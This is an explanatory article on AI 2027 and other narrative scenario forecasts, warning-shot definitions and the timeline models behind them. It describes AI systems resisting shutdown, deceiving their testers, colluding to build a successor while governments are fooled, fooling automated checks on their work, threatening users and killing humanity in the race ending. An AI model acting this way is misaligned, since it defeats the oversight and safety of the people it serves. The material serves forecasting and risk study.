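# Narrative Scenarios of Advanced AI and Whether a Warning Shot Will Precede Catastrophe

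## What scenario forecasts and warning shots are

A narrative scenario forecast is a dated, step-by-step story of one possible future, meant to be as plausible as its level of detail allows. Some forecasters use this form to describe the arrival of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its rivals from mid-2025 onwards, in chapters that each cover a few months.

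A warning shot is, roughly, an AI failure that falls short of irreversible catastrophe but could lead people in power to take larger dangers seriously. An irreversible catastrophe is one from which humanity cannot recover, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems. Writers on AI risk disagree about what exactly makes an event a warning shot.

### How a scenario differs from other forecasts

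In the early 2026 chapter of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff use AI assistants in their own research. As a result, Kokotajlo and colleagues write, "they are making algorithmic progress 50% faster than they would without AI assistants". Algorithmic progress means better methods for building AI, rather than bigger computers. The progress multiplier, which is how many times as fast AI progress runs with the help of AI systems, is therefore 1.5.

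A point forecast would give the same claim as just a number and a date (1.5, early 2026). A probability distribution would assign probabilities to the possible values, perhaps 10% to no speed-up by then and 10% to a doubling. A policy plan would recommend action, for instance that companies report such speed-ups to a regulator.

OpenBrain's executives realise that China could speed up its own research by nearly 50% if it stole the model, so security becomes more urgent. At this point the company can hold off only low-priority attacks from capable hacking groups. Because the scenario shows what follows from the 50% figure, a reader who doubts the figure can tell which later events to doubt as well.

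Adding events to a scenario makes it less probable, because the whole story comes true only if every event in it does. If each of ten steps has a 90% chance, given the ones before, the chance that all ten happen is about 35%. Kokotajlo and colleagues accept this and present their story as one of many possible futures.

In a November 2025 note, they explain that the year in the title, 2027, was their modal (single most likely) year for the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work). Their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. The mode and median can differ a good deal. For example, if a forecaster gives an event a 20% chance of happening in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and the rest later, the mode is 2027 but the median is 2030, when the total first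 passes 50%.

Scott Alexander, a blogger and co-author, is franker about this in *Introducing AI 2027*, a companion post on Astral Codex Ten. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who led the project, moved his median for an explosive acceleration in AI from 2027 to 2028 while the team was still writing. The team kept 2027 partly because it was still his mode, the year he thought most likely, and partly because changing it would have been inconvenient. Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario". Taken literally, that means about a 20% chance that events move at least as quickly.

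*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown", but it is not a policy plan. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that their goal is predictive accuracy and that they recommend neither ending.

### Terms that the scenarios rely on

Superintelligence means AI more intelligent than all humans. Takeoff is the period from the automation of AI research to superintelligence. Takeoff speed describes how long this period lasts, which might be months for a fast takeoff or many years for a slow one. Forecasters often judge how close AI research is to being automated by looking at an AI's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. A system with a two-hour horizon at 50% succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

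Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intended. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' scenario, OpenBrain, like real companies, has a written specification of the goals and rules that should guide its model, and trains the model to follow it. The model then behaves honestly in most tests, and the company's safety researchers ask why. It may be robustly committed to honesty, it may have learned honesty as a means to some other end, or it may have learned to be honest only about matters that the tests can check. The model would behave the same way in each case until it faced a situation where these possibilities led to different behaviour, and the researchers have no way to tell which is true by examining its internals.

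The point of no return is the moment after which catastrophe can no longer be prevented. It may come well before any harm is visible. Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, defines it a little more loosely, as the day on which people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He gives three examples:

- A superhuman AI exists, and its makers still keep it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, competitors will soon release their own, and too little time remains to persuade them of the danger.
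- Weaker AI systems have spread through the economy and are improving much faster than safety methods. They earn so much money that political opposition blocks any slowdown.
- AI tools for persuasion have damaged public reasoning so badly that neither governments nor AI projects will take the risk seriously.

No AI yet holds political power in any of these cases. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo adds that the "point" will probably be an extended period in which people gradually lose influence over the future. That would make the "point" hard to date, even in hindsight.

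### Where the term "warning shot" came from

Outside AI, a warning shot is a shot that a soldier or ship fires to make someone stop, without aiming to hit them. *What is a "warning shot"?*, an entry on AISafety.info, a reference site run by specialists and volunteers, traces the term's first use in the AI safety literature to the March 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In that essay, Christiano (2019), an AI alignment researcher, described how things might go wrong without a sudden attack by a single malicious machine.

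The phrase comes up in the essay's second half, which concerns AI systems that seek influence. These systems make themselves useful for a long time, but occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, or an automated police system starts seizing resources and resists being switched off. People understand roughly what is happening, but they cannot tell how large the overall risk is, and reducing it would be expensive. Christiano suggests that society may therefore not manage a response until it has "a clear warning shot". He adds that if people are good at eliminating small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

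Christiano used the phrase in passing and did not define it. Kokotajlo (2020) defined it a year later in a question to an online forum, *What are the most plausible AI safety warning shot scenarios?* He meant an event that makes a substantial fraction of the relevant people, such as governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. In a later edit he specified that the event must change the minds of more than half of those who are sceptical or dismissive at the time. His example was an AI about as clever as a very clever human politician, which escapes, tries to take over the world, and gets as far as North Korea before someone stops it.

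One respondent objected that the standard was too strict, because COVID-19 would probably not count as a warning shot for worse pandemics, and there might never again be a warning shot for any existential risk. The respondent had more ordinary trouble in mind, such as AI employees that embezzle funds, AI assistants that threaten their users and AI soldiers that desert.

The term has since appeared in longer research papers. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), a report by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, has a section on warning shots, which it treats as tangible evidence from the behaviour of early AI agents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, equates a warning shot with an AI emergency and asks how governments should prepare for one. It also asks whether researchers could set up controlled scenarios to serve as convincing warning shots, which extends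 the term to demonstrations.

### Definition by effect and definition by event

Kokotajlo defines a warning shot by its effect, so any event counts if it makes enough people more worried. Taken strictly, this can include things that are not failures, such as an exceptionally persuasive book. *Warning shot*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, mentions that example but calls it a "warning sign", a wider term, and uses "warning shot" only for a global catastrophe that lowers existential risk by raising concern about future catastrophes.

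The alternative is to define a warning shot as a certain kind of failure, however people interpret it. *Preparing for a warning shot* defines it as "a non-existential public display of misalignment". *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, defines it as a limited, non-existential disaster, a "Chernobyl moment" for AGI.

AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) notes that writers use these terms inconsistently and lists several related ones. A "fire alarm", a term from a 2017 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, makes it common knowledge that action is due and socially acceptable. A "Sputnik moment" sets a country on a new course, often because it has discovered that a competitor is ahead. AISafety.info calls the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant a notable warning shot, but AI Impacts rates the harm as too small to measure,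 so the accident could not qualify under the Forum's definition.

The choice of definition determines which claims make sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot would not by itself slow a race between AI developers, because the winner would still expect to take nearly everything. That claim is open to debate if "warning shot" means a kind of disaster, but if it means whatever produces the alarm, the definition already answers part of the question. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 forum post, separates the disaster from the response and asks how likely a "successful" warning shot is, meaning one that leads to effective action. That test is stricter than Kokotajlo's, since people can become worried and still do nothing.

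### The objection that the term is circular

In *What Is an 'AI Warning Shot'?*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against defining a warning shot by its effect. His example is Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023. A few observers saw this as an early sign of dangerous behaviour, while others found it funny or thought it was a bug that Microsoft could easily patch. Gwern writes that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". If warning shots are defined by their effect, someone who promises to worry about AI after one has committed to nothing, because only an event that convinces them would count.

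He also explains why observers can disagree about the same near miss. Because nothing terrible happened, a person can see it as a narrow escape or as proof that the danger was exaggerated. He compares this to the false alarms of the Cold War, which some people treat as evidence of luck and others as evidence that nuclear war was never going to happen. An AI that tries to do harm but lacks the ability will tend to look incompetent, even endearing, as a small child does when making threats.

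The objection is right about promises and explanations, but Kokotajlo's definition is still useful for forecasting. "Bestseller" is also defined by effect. Calling a book a bestseller doesn't explain its sales, but a publisher can sensibly ask whether a book will become one. Kokotajlo was asking the same kind of question, and his threshold of one half makes the answer checkable. However, it is redundant to say that a warning shot will come and that society will *therefore* respond, because the response is already part of the definition.

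From here on, "warning shot" means an AI failure or incident short of irreversible catastrophe that could move decision-makers to take larger risks seriously. Deciding whether an incident could do this takes judgement, but people can base that judgement on what the incident reveals, before they know how anyone reacted. An incident can therefore be a warning shot even if everyone ignores it.

### Why a scenario has to take a position on warnings

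Every scenario, as a story with dated events, contains a judgement about whether a warning shot will come before the point of no return and whether anyone with power will act on it. Even a scenario without incidents implies that none will happen or that none will matter. A forecast that gives only a date for superintelligence can leave warnings out.

Much depends on the warning interval, meaning the time between AI first being able to cause alarming harm and first being able to cause irreversible harm. Suppose this interval would last two years at the ordinary pace of progress. A progress multiplier of 5 would shorten it to about five months, leaving a government little time to investigate an incident, let alone legislate. A loud alarm may also come too late. *What convincing warning shot could help prevent extinction* suggests that a really large warning shot might come only after the point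 of no return.

Christiano's essay describes two undated scenarios. In the first, people hand over more and more decisions to systems that pursue easily measured goals, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. In the second, the breakdown is obvious but leaves no chance to correct course.

Before anything in its story has gone badly wrong, *AI 2027* assumes that visible failures become milder and that outsiders see less. In the chapter for late 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues write that AI systems in public use no longer produce incidents as extreme as those of 2023 and 2024, such as Sydney. By early 2026, OpenBrain cites its models' skill at AI research as a reason for *not* informing the public, whose understanding of the most advanced systems falls further behind.

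## How AI 2027 and similar scenarios were written

In August 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a shorter forerunner of *AI 2027*. The blog post described the next five years of AI as a year-by-year history. He had planned to continue to AGI and beyond but stopped at 2026.

Kokotajlo and colleagues credit the post with foreseeing chain-of-thought reasoning (in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers), American controls on chip exports and training runs that cost $100 million. Astral Codex Ten lists some misses. Kokotajlo expected the chip controls in mid-2024 and expected AI to beat people at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation, in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. Both accounts come from people who worked on the sequel, so they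 may be generous.

OpenAI hired Kokotajlo the following year, and while he worked there he could say little in public about where AI was heading. After he left in 2024, he founded a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, to write the rest of the scenario.

### One period at a time

In the 2026 AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, co-author Eli Lifland recalls writing a first draft in early 2024 with a little help from Kokotajlo. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-2024. Romeo Dean made the forecasts of computing power and security, and Scott Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

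Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they started AI 2027 from the present and wrote the first period, up to mid-2025. Then they asked what would happen next, wrote the following period, and carried on until they reached an ending. They scrapped the result and started again many times, until they had a version they found plausible. They say that they were not trying to reach any particular ending.

Working forwards forces the writers to give each event a cause. In the published story, OpenBrain uses its models to speed up its own research, which makes the models worth stealing. Its security is too weak to stop a foreign government, so China steals one. Because the theft keeps China close behind, OpenBrain's leaders are reluctant to pause when their staff come to distrust the company's newest AI. Starting again lets the writers change an early choice that looked harmless but led, several chapters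 later, to something implausible.

Lifland explained to AXRP that the method also has a weakness: a story made only of likely steps is calmer than the real future will probably be. If some extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who always picks the likeliest continuation will leave it out every time, even though the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three. Lifland says that the team tried to allow for this but probably should have included more strange events, even though each one would have given critics something to attack.

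### Exercises, reviewers and a second ending

The team also used tabletop exercises, in which a group acts out how a situation might develop. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, each exercise takes four hours and involves 8 to 14 people. Past participants include congressional staff, journalists, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The exercise begins in a fictional April 2027, when an American company has just built an AI that codes better than any human and China has stolen a copy.

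The designers start there because it is the last period in the scenario that feels to them "anywhere close to a robust prediction". They expect major governments to consider extreme moves after that. The exercises vary widely from then on. Most end with superintelligence and all involve cyberattacks, but the AI follows human intentions in only some of them. Some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. Neither happens in the published plot, which is one of many possible paths from the same starting position. The exercises are evidence only of how informed people think governments would behave, and real governments may act differently.

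Kokotajlo and colleagues report that about 25 exercises informed the scenario and that more than 100 people commented on it, including dozens of experts in AI governance and dozens in technical work. The project's *About Us* page gives different totals, with "more than a dozen" exercises behind the scenario, over 30 run altogether, and hundreds of reviewers. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, supplied independent forecasts of timelines, takeoff and revenue.

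The team finished the race ending first. They then wrote the slowdown ending from roughly the same premises because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome as well. Lifland told AXRP that the team also wrote it because a single ending might have made them look more confident than they were, and because they wanted to find out what success would require.

The team struggled to write the second ending. For a while, they tried to write one that would still end well if solving alignment took longer than a two- or three-month slowdown, but they could not make the international politics realistic. Lifland agrees that humanity is luckier than it should expect to be at several points in the published version. The failed attempt shows that the team could not imagine governments giving researchers much more time, but it is weaker evidence about what governments would really do.

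### The plot of AI 2027

The story follows OpenBrain, which stands in for whichever American company is ahead, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival. OpenBrain's models are called Agent-0 to Agent-5. Kokotajlo and colleagues date the main events as follows:

- Mid-2025: Companies advertise AI agents as personal assistants. The agents are unreliable, but more specialised ones begin to change the work of programmers and researchers.
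- Late 2025: OpenBrain builds the biggest datacentres in the world and trains Agent-1, which is especially good at helping with AI research.
- Early 2026: OpenBrain releases Agent-1 to the public. Inside the company, the progress multiplier is 1.5.
- Mid-2026: The Chinese government starts to bring the country's AI research together around DeepCent, which is about six months behind.
- Late 2026: OpenBrain releases a version of Agent-1 that costs a tenth as much. AI starts to take some jobs, and junior programmers have trouble finding work.
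- January and February 2027: OpenBrain keeps Agent-2, which triples the pace of algorithmic progress, for its own use. China steals it.
- March 2027: Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, and the multiplier rises to 4.
- July 2027: OpenBrain announces that it has achieved AGI and releases a smaller model, Agent-3-mini.
- September 2027: Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and the multiplier is about 50. Researchers find signs that it is misaligned.
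- October 2027: A whistleblower tells the press. A committee of company leaders and government officials votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which OpenBrain is using internally by November 2027. December is probably the last month in which humans could plausibly keep control. During 2028, AI directs the construction of robot economies in the United States and China. In 2029, the two countries' AIs, both misaligned, agree to replace themselves with a joint successor, Consensus-1, and the governments believe they have made peace. Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030.

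In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and trains Safer-1, a less capable model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes AI research 20 times faster, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. The President makes OpenBrain's main American rivals sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which protects its lead over DeepCent. Safer-4, an aligned superintelligence, arrives in April 2028, and the United States and China agree on a treaty that July. By 2030, most people are well off, although a very small group controls the AI.

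Each vote is 6–4, so two people changing their minds would be enough to switch from one ending to the other.

### Which parts came from models and which from judgement

*AI 2027* comes with research supplements on computing power, timelines, takeoff, AI goals and security. Lifland told AXRP that the team wrote only some parts of the story around numbers it had already run.

The forecast of computing power comes closest. Dean did most of it early, and the team put the results straight into the story. They could adjust the numbers later without much trouble, because small changes made little difference to the plot.

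To decide what goals the AI would have, the team listed hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. In that hypothesis, AI systems come to value things that are useful for almost any purpose, such as power, as ends in themselves. Lifland remembers that the team gave it a probability of only perhaps 10% or 20%.

The AI 2027 team mostly made its timelines and takeoff forecasts after writing the plot. Moving the story to 2028, or making takeoff twice as slow, would have required extensive rewriting, so the team made few such changes. The takeoff forecast did affect the spacing between the automation of coding, the automation of all AI research and superintelligence. Otherwise, Lifland says, the two supplements containing these forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning.

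The year 2027 came from Kokotajlo's judgement when the project began. He thought AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks, which require them to notice their own mistakes and change approach. Developers had not yet done much training for such tasks, and he thought a few more orders of magnitude of it might be enough. He also could not think of a benchmark that AI systems would still be failing after 2027.

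The team had mostly finished writing when METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published its data on time horizons, which provided a trend to extrapolate. The data and the simple forecast built on them changed some minds. Lifland's median for AGI moved from the mid-2030s, a year before publication, to about 2031. The modelling therefore influenced the forecasters' beliefs more than the story they published.

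The story's later predictions also have less support. Up to the end of 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues mostly extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. They predict, for example, that agents in mid-2025 will score 65% on OSWorld, a test of basic computer tasks on which OpenAI's Operator agent had scored 38%. During 2027 in the story, AI starts to speed up AI research, so extending existing trends no longer helps. That year, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly happen up to about five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years.

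The last part of the race ending is the least well supported. The AI kills humanity more than two years after superintelligence arrives, and Lifland told AXRP that the team did not think much about the exact timing. Their general idea was that an AI already in control loses little by waiting until its robots can keep it running without people. Lifland also puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans, as it does in this ending, at less than 50%, and says that many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

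Giving one company, OpenBrain, such a large lead in *AI 2027* was another choice. Lifland thinks a closer contest would probably narrow the gap between what a company's internal models can do and what the public can see, though it might make the race more dangerous. The lead affects how the story treats warnings, since the public understands so little partly because OpenBrain is far enough ahead to keep its best models to itself.

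### The most likely year and the median year

Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write what they thought most likely on the large questions, such as the date, whether the AI is misaligned and how much the government gets involved. For the smaller details, they had to pick something specific, knowing it would probably be wrong.

The "most likely" date was the mode of the forecast, not the median. Forecasts of when a technology will arrive tend to have a long tail of late dates. AGI, for example, cannot arrive earlier than today but might take decades longer than expected. The table below shows two invented forecasts with this shape, made a year apart by the same forecaster. In the second, the forecaster considers an early arrival slightly less likely.

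| Year of arrival | First forecast | Running total | Second forecast | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 5% | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| 2027 | 20% | 25% | 14% | 18% |
| 2028 | 16% | 41% | 12% | 30% |
| 2029 | 12% | 53% | 11% | 41% |
| 2030 | 9% | 62% | 10% | 51% |
| All later years | 38% | 100% | 49% | 100% |

The mode is 2027 in both forecasts, but the median moves from 2029 to 2030. Comparing the first forecast's mode with the second's median makes a one-year shift in the median look like a three-year delay.

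Several newspapers made a mistake of this kind, according to *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a January 2026 post by Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead. The Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror compared the old mode with a newer model's prediction for median settings. The three writers admit that the comparison was tricky, because they had not displayed their old medians or their new mode very prominently. Lifland also told AXRP that the title *AI 2027* led people to focus on the exact year more than the team had expected.

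The real forecasts moved, but by less than the headlines suggested. In early 2026, Lifland said that Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2028 to 2030 since publication, while his most likely year was around 2028 or 2029.

Skew also affects any story written one step at a time. Suppose automating coding has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten, and the next step, from there to superintelligence, independently has the same odds. One year is both the mode and the median for each step, so a writer who picks the most likely outcome at each step will describe a two-year path. But both steps take one year only 36% of the time. Otherwise the total is at least eleven years, and the median total is eleven.

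Lifland's numbers show a milder version of this. His medians for the automation of coding and for AGI were three years apart, but his median for the time between the two events was only 1.25 years. The effect is weaker if fast steps tend to go together, and he thinks they do, because if coding turns out to be easy to automate, the remaining steps are probably easier too. Even so, a scenario written period by period will tend to run faster than its authors' overall median, as *AI 2027* did.

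### Other scenarios

AI Futures Project offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to *AI 2027* and named three earlier scenarios that would have met its standard: *AI and Leviathan*, *A History of the Future* and *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*. Lifland told AXRP that some people submitted new scenarios, but that the entries were less exciting than he had hoped, especially given how much attention *AI 2027* received.

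*Thoughts on AI 2027*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), responds to the story section by section and sketches alternatives. It predicts slightly slower progress and a more chaotic world, with worse information security, more rogue agents and more anger about whether AI systems are people. In January 2026, AI Futures Project published Steven Veld's scenario *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, and it has since added a longer one, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

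The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, used a different method for its *Advanced AI Possible Futures*. Its researchers studied earlier scenario projects, consulted experts, and wrote a set of scenarios that differ along several dimensions. Such a set can cover a range of futures without identifying the most likely one. CFG describes the scenarios as "not predictive" and wants them to help governments prepare.

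*Plateau*, one of the set, describes slow progress. Developers run short of data, and AI agents learn to fool the automated systems that check their work instead of mastering their tasks. American investment stalls, while Europe builds on open-source models. By 2027, the most interesting work is on smaller, cheaper models that run locally and suit particular languages and communities. The story then splits into variants set in 2029. In *A Bright Winter*, slower and more decentralised AI brings trust and wide access. *Decentralised Mayhem* is the darker variant.

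The blog essay *AI in 2035* also rejects early superintelligence as very unlikely for technical reasons. It argues that technical objections are not enough, and that people also need vivid stories of a good future to build one.

The table compares these with the two endings of *AI 2027*.

| Scenario | Purpose | Arrival of superintelligence | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years* (Joshua Clymer, February 2025) | Warning | About 2027 | AI takes over |
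| *AI 2027*, race ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) | Prediction | Late 2027 | AI kills almost everyone in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending (Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025) | Prediction of how things could go well | April 2028 | Peace and wealth, with a small group in control |
| *Plateau* (CFG, 2025) | Preparation for one of several possible futures | None | AI is useful but narrow |
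| *AI in 2035* | Recommendation of a future to aim for | Not soon, in the writer's view | People live well alongside AI |

Averaging these dates or treating them as a survey of opinion would be a mistake. Someone writing a warning has a reason to choose a fast and dangerous path, and CFG included a plateau so that governments would consider the possibility, whether or not its researchers expected one. Of the scenarios in the table, only the race ending of *AI 2027* was written to describe what its authors thought most likely to happen.

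## How scenarios date the automation of coding

In *AI 2027*, superintelligence follows the automation of coding within a year, so the date of that step matters a great deal. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), a supplement to the scenario, estimates when the leading company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that finishes coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best human research engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. The AI has to write the code for experiments, but it does not have to decide which experiments are worth running.

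Later versions of the forecast mostly use a lower bar, the Automated Coder. An AI meets this bar if the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding. Dates for a superhuman coder and an Automated Coder are therefore not directly comparable.

### From a time horizon to a date

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two methods extends METR's trend in time horizons. They started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2025.

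Next they chose the horizon at which coding would count as automated. Jurkovic chose a month and a half and Lifland chose ten years, both in working time at 2,000 hours a year. Lifland thought six months would be enough if METR's tasks were like real work and the people timed on them were the best engineers, with strong incentives. He raised the figure to ten years because neither condition held. His 80% interval for it ran from one month to 1,200 years.

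In METR's data, horizons had doubled about every 7 months since 2019 and about every 3.5 months since 2024, although the second figure was based on few models. Lifland and Jurkovic chose a doubling time of 4.5 months. About 10 doublings separate 15 minutes from Jurkovic's threshold, and about 16 separate it from Lifland's. If the doubling time stays constant, Jurkovic's threshold is reached in late 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031, a gap of more than two years that comes entirely from their different thresholds.

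Finally, they added about four months for the AI to become cheap and fast enough, and subtracted about one month because companies' internal models were better than the ones METR had tested. They also assumed that AI would speed up AI research along the way, which brought the dates forward.

### When each doubling is shorter than the last

Even before counting any help from AI, Lifland gave a 45% chance that the doublings would all take the same time, a 45% chance that they would get shorter and a 10% chance that they would get longer. Forecasters call growth with shortening doublings "superexponential". In the model's superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

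If the first doubling takes D and each later one is shorter by a fraction a, then n doublings take D + D(1 − a) + D(1 − a)² and so on, for n terms. The sum is

D(1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

As n grows, (1 − a)^n shrinks towards zero, so the total time never exceeds D/a. The curve passes every horizon, however long, within that time.

As an illustration, not a forecast, suppose that AI has a horizon of 16 hours today and that coding counts as automated at 2,000 working hours. The horizon must then grow 125-fold, which is about 7 doublings. If each doubling takes 4 months, this growth takes 28 months. If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, it takes about 21 months, and the horizon exceeds any finite length before month 40.

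| Months from now | Horizon if every doubling takes 4 months | Horizon if each doubling is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16 hours | 16 hours |
| 12 | 128 hours | About 170 hours |
| 24 | About 1,000 hours | About 6,600 hours |
| 36 | About 8,200 hours | About 60 million hours |
| 40 | About 16,000 hours | No limit |

The threshold also matters less if doubling times shorten. If coding counted as automated only at 20,000 hours, the date would be 13 months later with constant doubling times but less than 6 months later with shortening ones.

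### From benchmark tasks to real work

Lifland put more weight on the second method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, METR's set of automatically scored AI research engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when an AI would match what the best human could do on these tasks in eight hours. Then they listed the ways a company's real work is harder and estimated how many months of progress, at the pace of 2024, it would take to overcome each one.

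The table gives the median estimates in months. Those for FutureSearch combine the views of two of its professional forecasters.

| What the AI still has to learn | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that take a person about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several projects that depend on each other | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
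| The company's own specialised work | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Low cost and high speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything the list leaves out | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

The largest disagreement is about how well AI agents would work without feedback. On RE-Bench, an agent can check its score at any time. The FutureSearch forecasters pointed out that AI agents checked roughly 25 to 37 times an hour, while human experts checked about 3 times. An agent that depends on constant scoring may do much worse when nobody can score the work. Lifland expected an AI that could finish month-long projects to have already learned most of what it needed to work without scores.

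Redwood Research's more recent *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* gives FutureSearch's worry some support. It describes AI agents that complete very large software projects by repeatedly testing and correcting their work. On many other kinds of task, poor judgement still holds them back, and they have trouble recognising their own mistakes. So the gap exists, but this evidence doesn't establish whether closing it takes 6 months or 18.

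Lifland's median date for a superhuman coder was August 2027 using the time horizon extension method and December 2028 using the benchmarks and gaps method. His overall median was 2030, because he thought factors the models left out were more likely to delay it than to speed it up. FutureSearch's overall median was 2033. The scenario's date of March 2027 was earlier than all of these medians, though 2027 was one of the most likely single years in the models.

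### titotal's critique and the replies

In June 2025, a physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model and its code. The forecasters answered it point by point in AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*.

titotal's most striking objection concerns the curve with shortening doublings. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a reduction of 10%, the limit D/a is 45 months, which falls at the end of 2028. The starting horizon does not appear in that formula. An AI with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would therefore reach an infinite horizon on the same day as one with a horizon of 15 minutes. A forecast that is supposed to depend on what AI can do now should not behave like this.

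AI Futures Project replies that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. The forecasters think doublings get easier because of the skills an AI already has, so a much weaker AI would be at an earlier, slower point on the same curve. Its horizon would take years to reach 15 minutes, and a 4.5-month doubling would come only after that.

This addresses the nanosecond example, but the forecast still depends on the 4.5 months and the 10%. The forecasters had data for the 4.5 months. They admit that they spent little time on the shape of the curve and used a simple one, and the original model treated the 10% as certain.

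titotal also argued that the evidence for this shape was thin, since many different curves fit METR's few data points and lead to very different dates. The forecasters agree, and say that they rely mainly on two conceptual arguments.

One argument for faster-than-exponential growth is that an AI's time horizon must become infinite at some point. METR measures tasks by human working time, so an AI that was better than people at coding tasks of every length might never fall below an 80% success rate, however long the task. If AI can reach that level after a finite amount of progress, its horizon must at some stage grow faster than any constant doubling time allows. Lifland tests this with a thought experiment. Suppose a human coder has only a 2% chance of finishing a task in the time allowed. A copy of that coder running 100 times as fast could make 100 attempts. If the attempts are independent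 and the coder can recognise a success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%.

The other argument is about the skills each doubling requires. An AI going from one-minute to two-minute tasks mostly has to learn more facts and techniques, while one going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks mostly has to get better at planning, dividing up work and noticing mistakes. These latter skills are useful many times in almost any long task, so a small improvement in them should extend the horizon a long way.

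Both arguments give better reason to think that doublings will eventually shorten than to think they will do so at any particular time. AI Futures Project accepts that the doubling time could stay nearly constant until shortly before the limit, though its forecasters think this less likely. Lifland's intuition is that the shortening becomes substantial for tasks that take weeks or months. He also estimated how hard various jumps in task length would be, before working out what his estimates implied. Comparing jumps of hours with jumps of weeks implied that each doubling was about 7% shorter than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied about 30%. These results do not fit a constant 10% shortening at every task length.

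By 2026, Lifland put the probability that doublings would get shorter at 90%, twice his original figure. He told AXRP that if his theory is right, the drop in success rates from shorter to longer tasks should become less steep over time. His confidence rose even though he said this did not seem to be happening yet.

On several other points, titotal found plain mistakes:

- **The speed-up from AI.** Lifland meant the progress multiplier to reach about 1.9 halfway to a superhuman coder, but the code gave about 3.1. When titotal ran the model backwards, it implied that AI had made research slower in earlier years than it would have been with no AI at all. Correcting this error alone moved the median back by about 9 months.
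- **The graph.** The *AI 2027* website showed METR's data with a steeply rising curve, which did not come from the model. The forecasters had drawn it separately, with doublings that shortened by 15% instead of 10%. They later found that a coding error had also given it the wrong shape.
- **RE-Bench.** The write-up showed a curve fitted to past scores, but the simulation used dates that the forecasters had chosen themselves. They say that the write-up included those dates, and agree that it was unclear.

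AI Futures Project apologised for the graph but thinks titotal exaggerates its importance. It argues that the mistaken curve showed longer horizons in 2025 than the model's central path did, so two of the authors understated their case when they presented new AI systems landing on the curve as mild support for the forecast. That is a fair point about the direction of the error, but readers who compared new results with the curve still weren't testing the model they thought they were.

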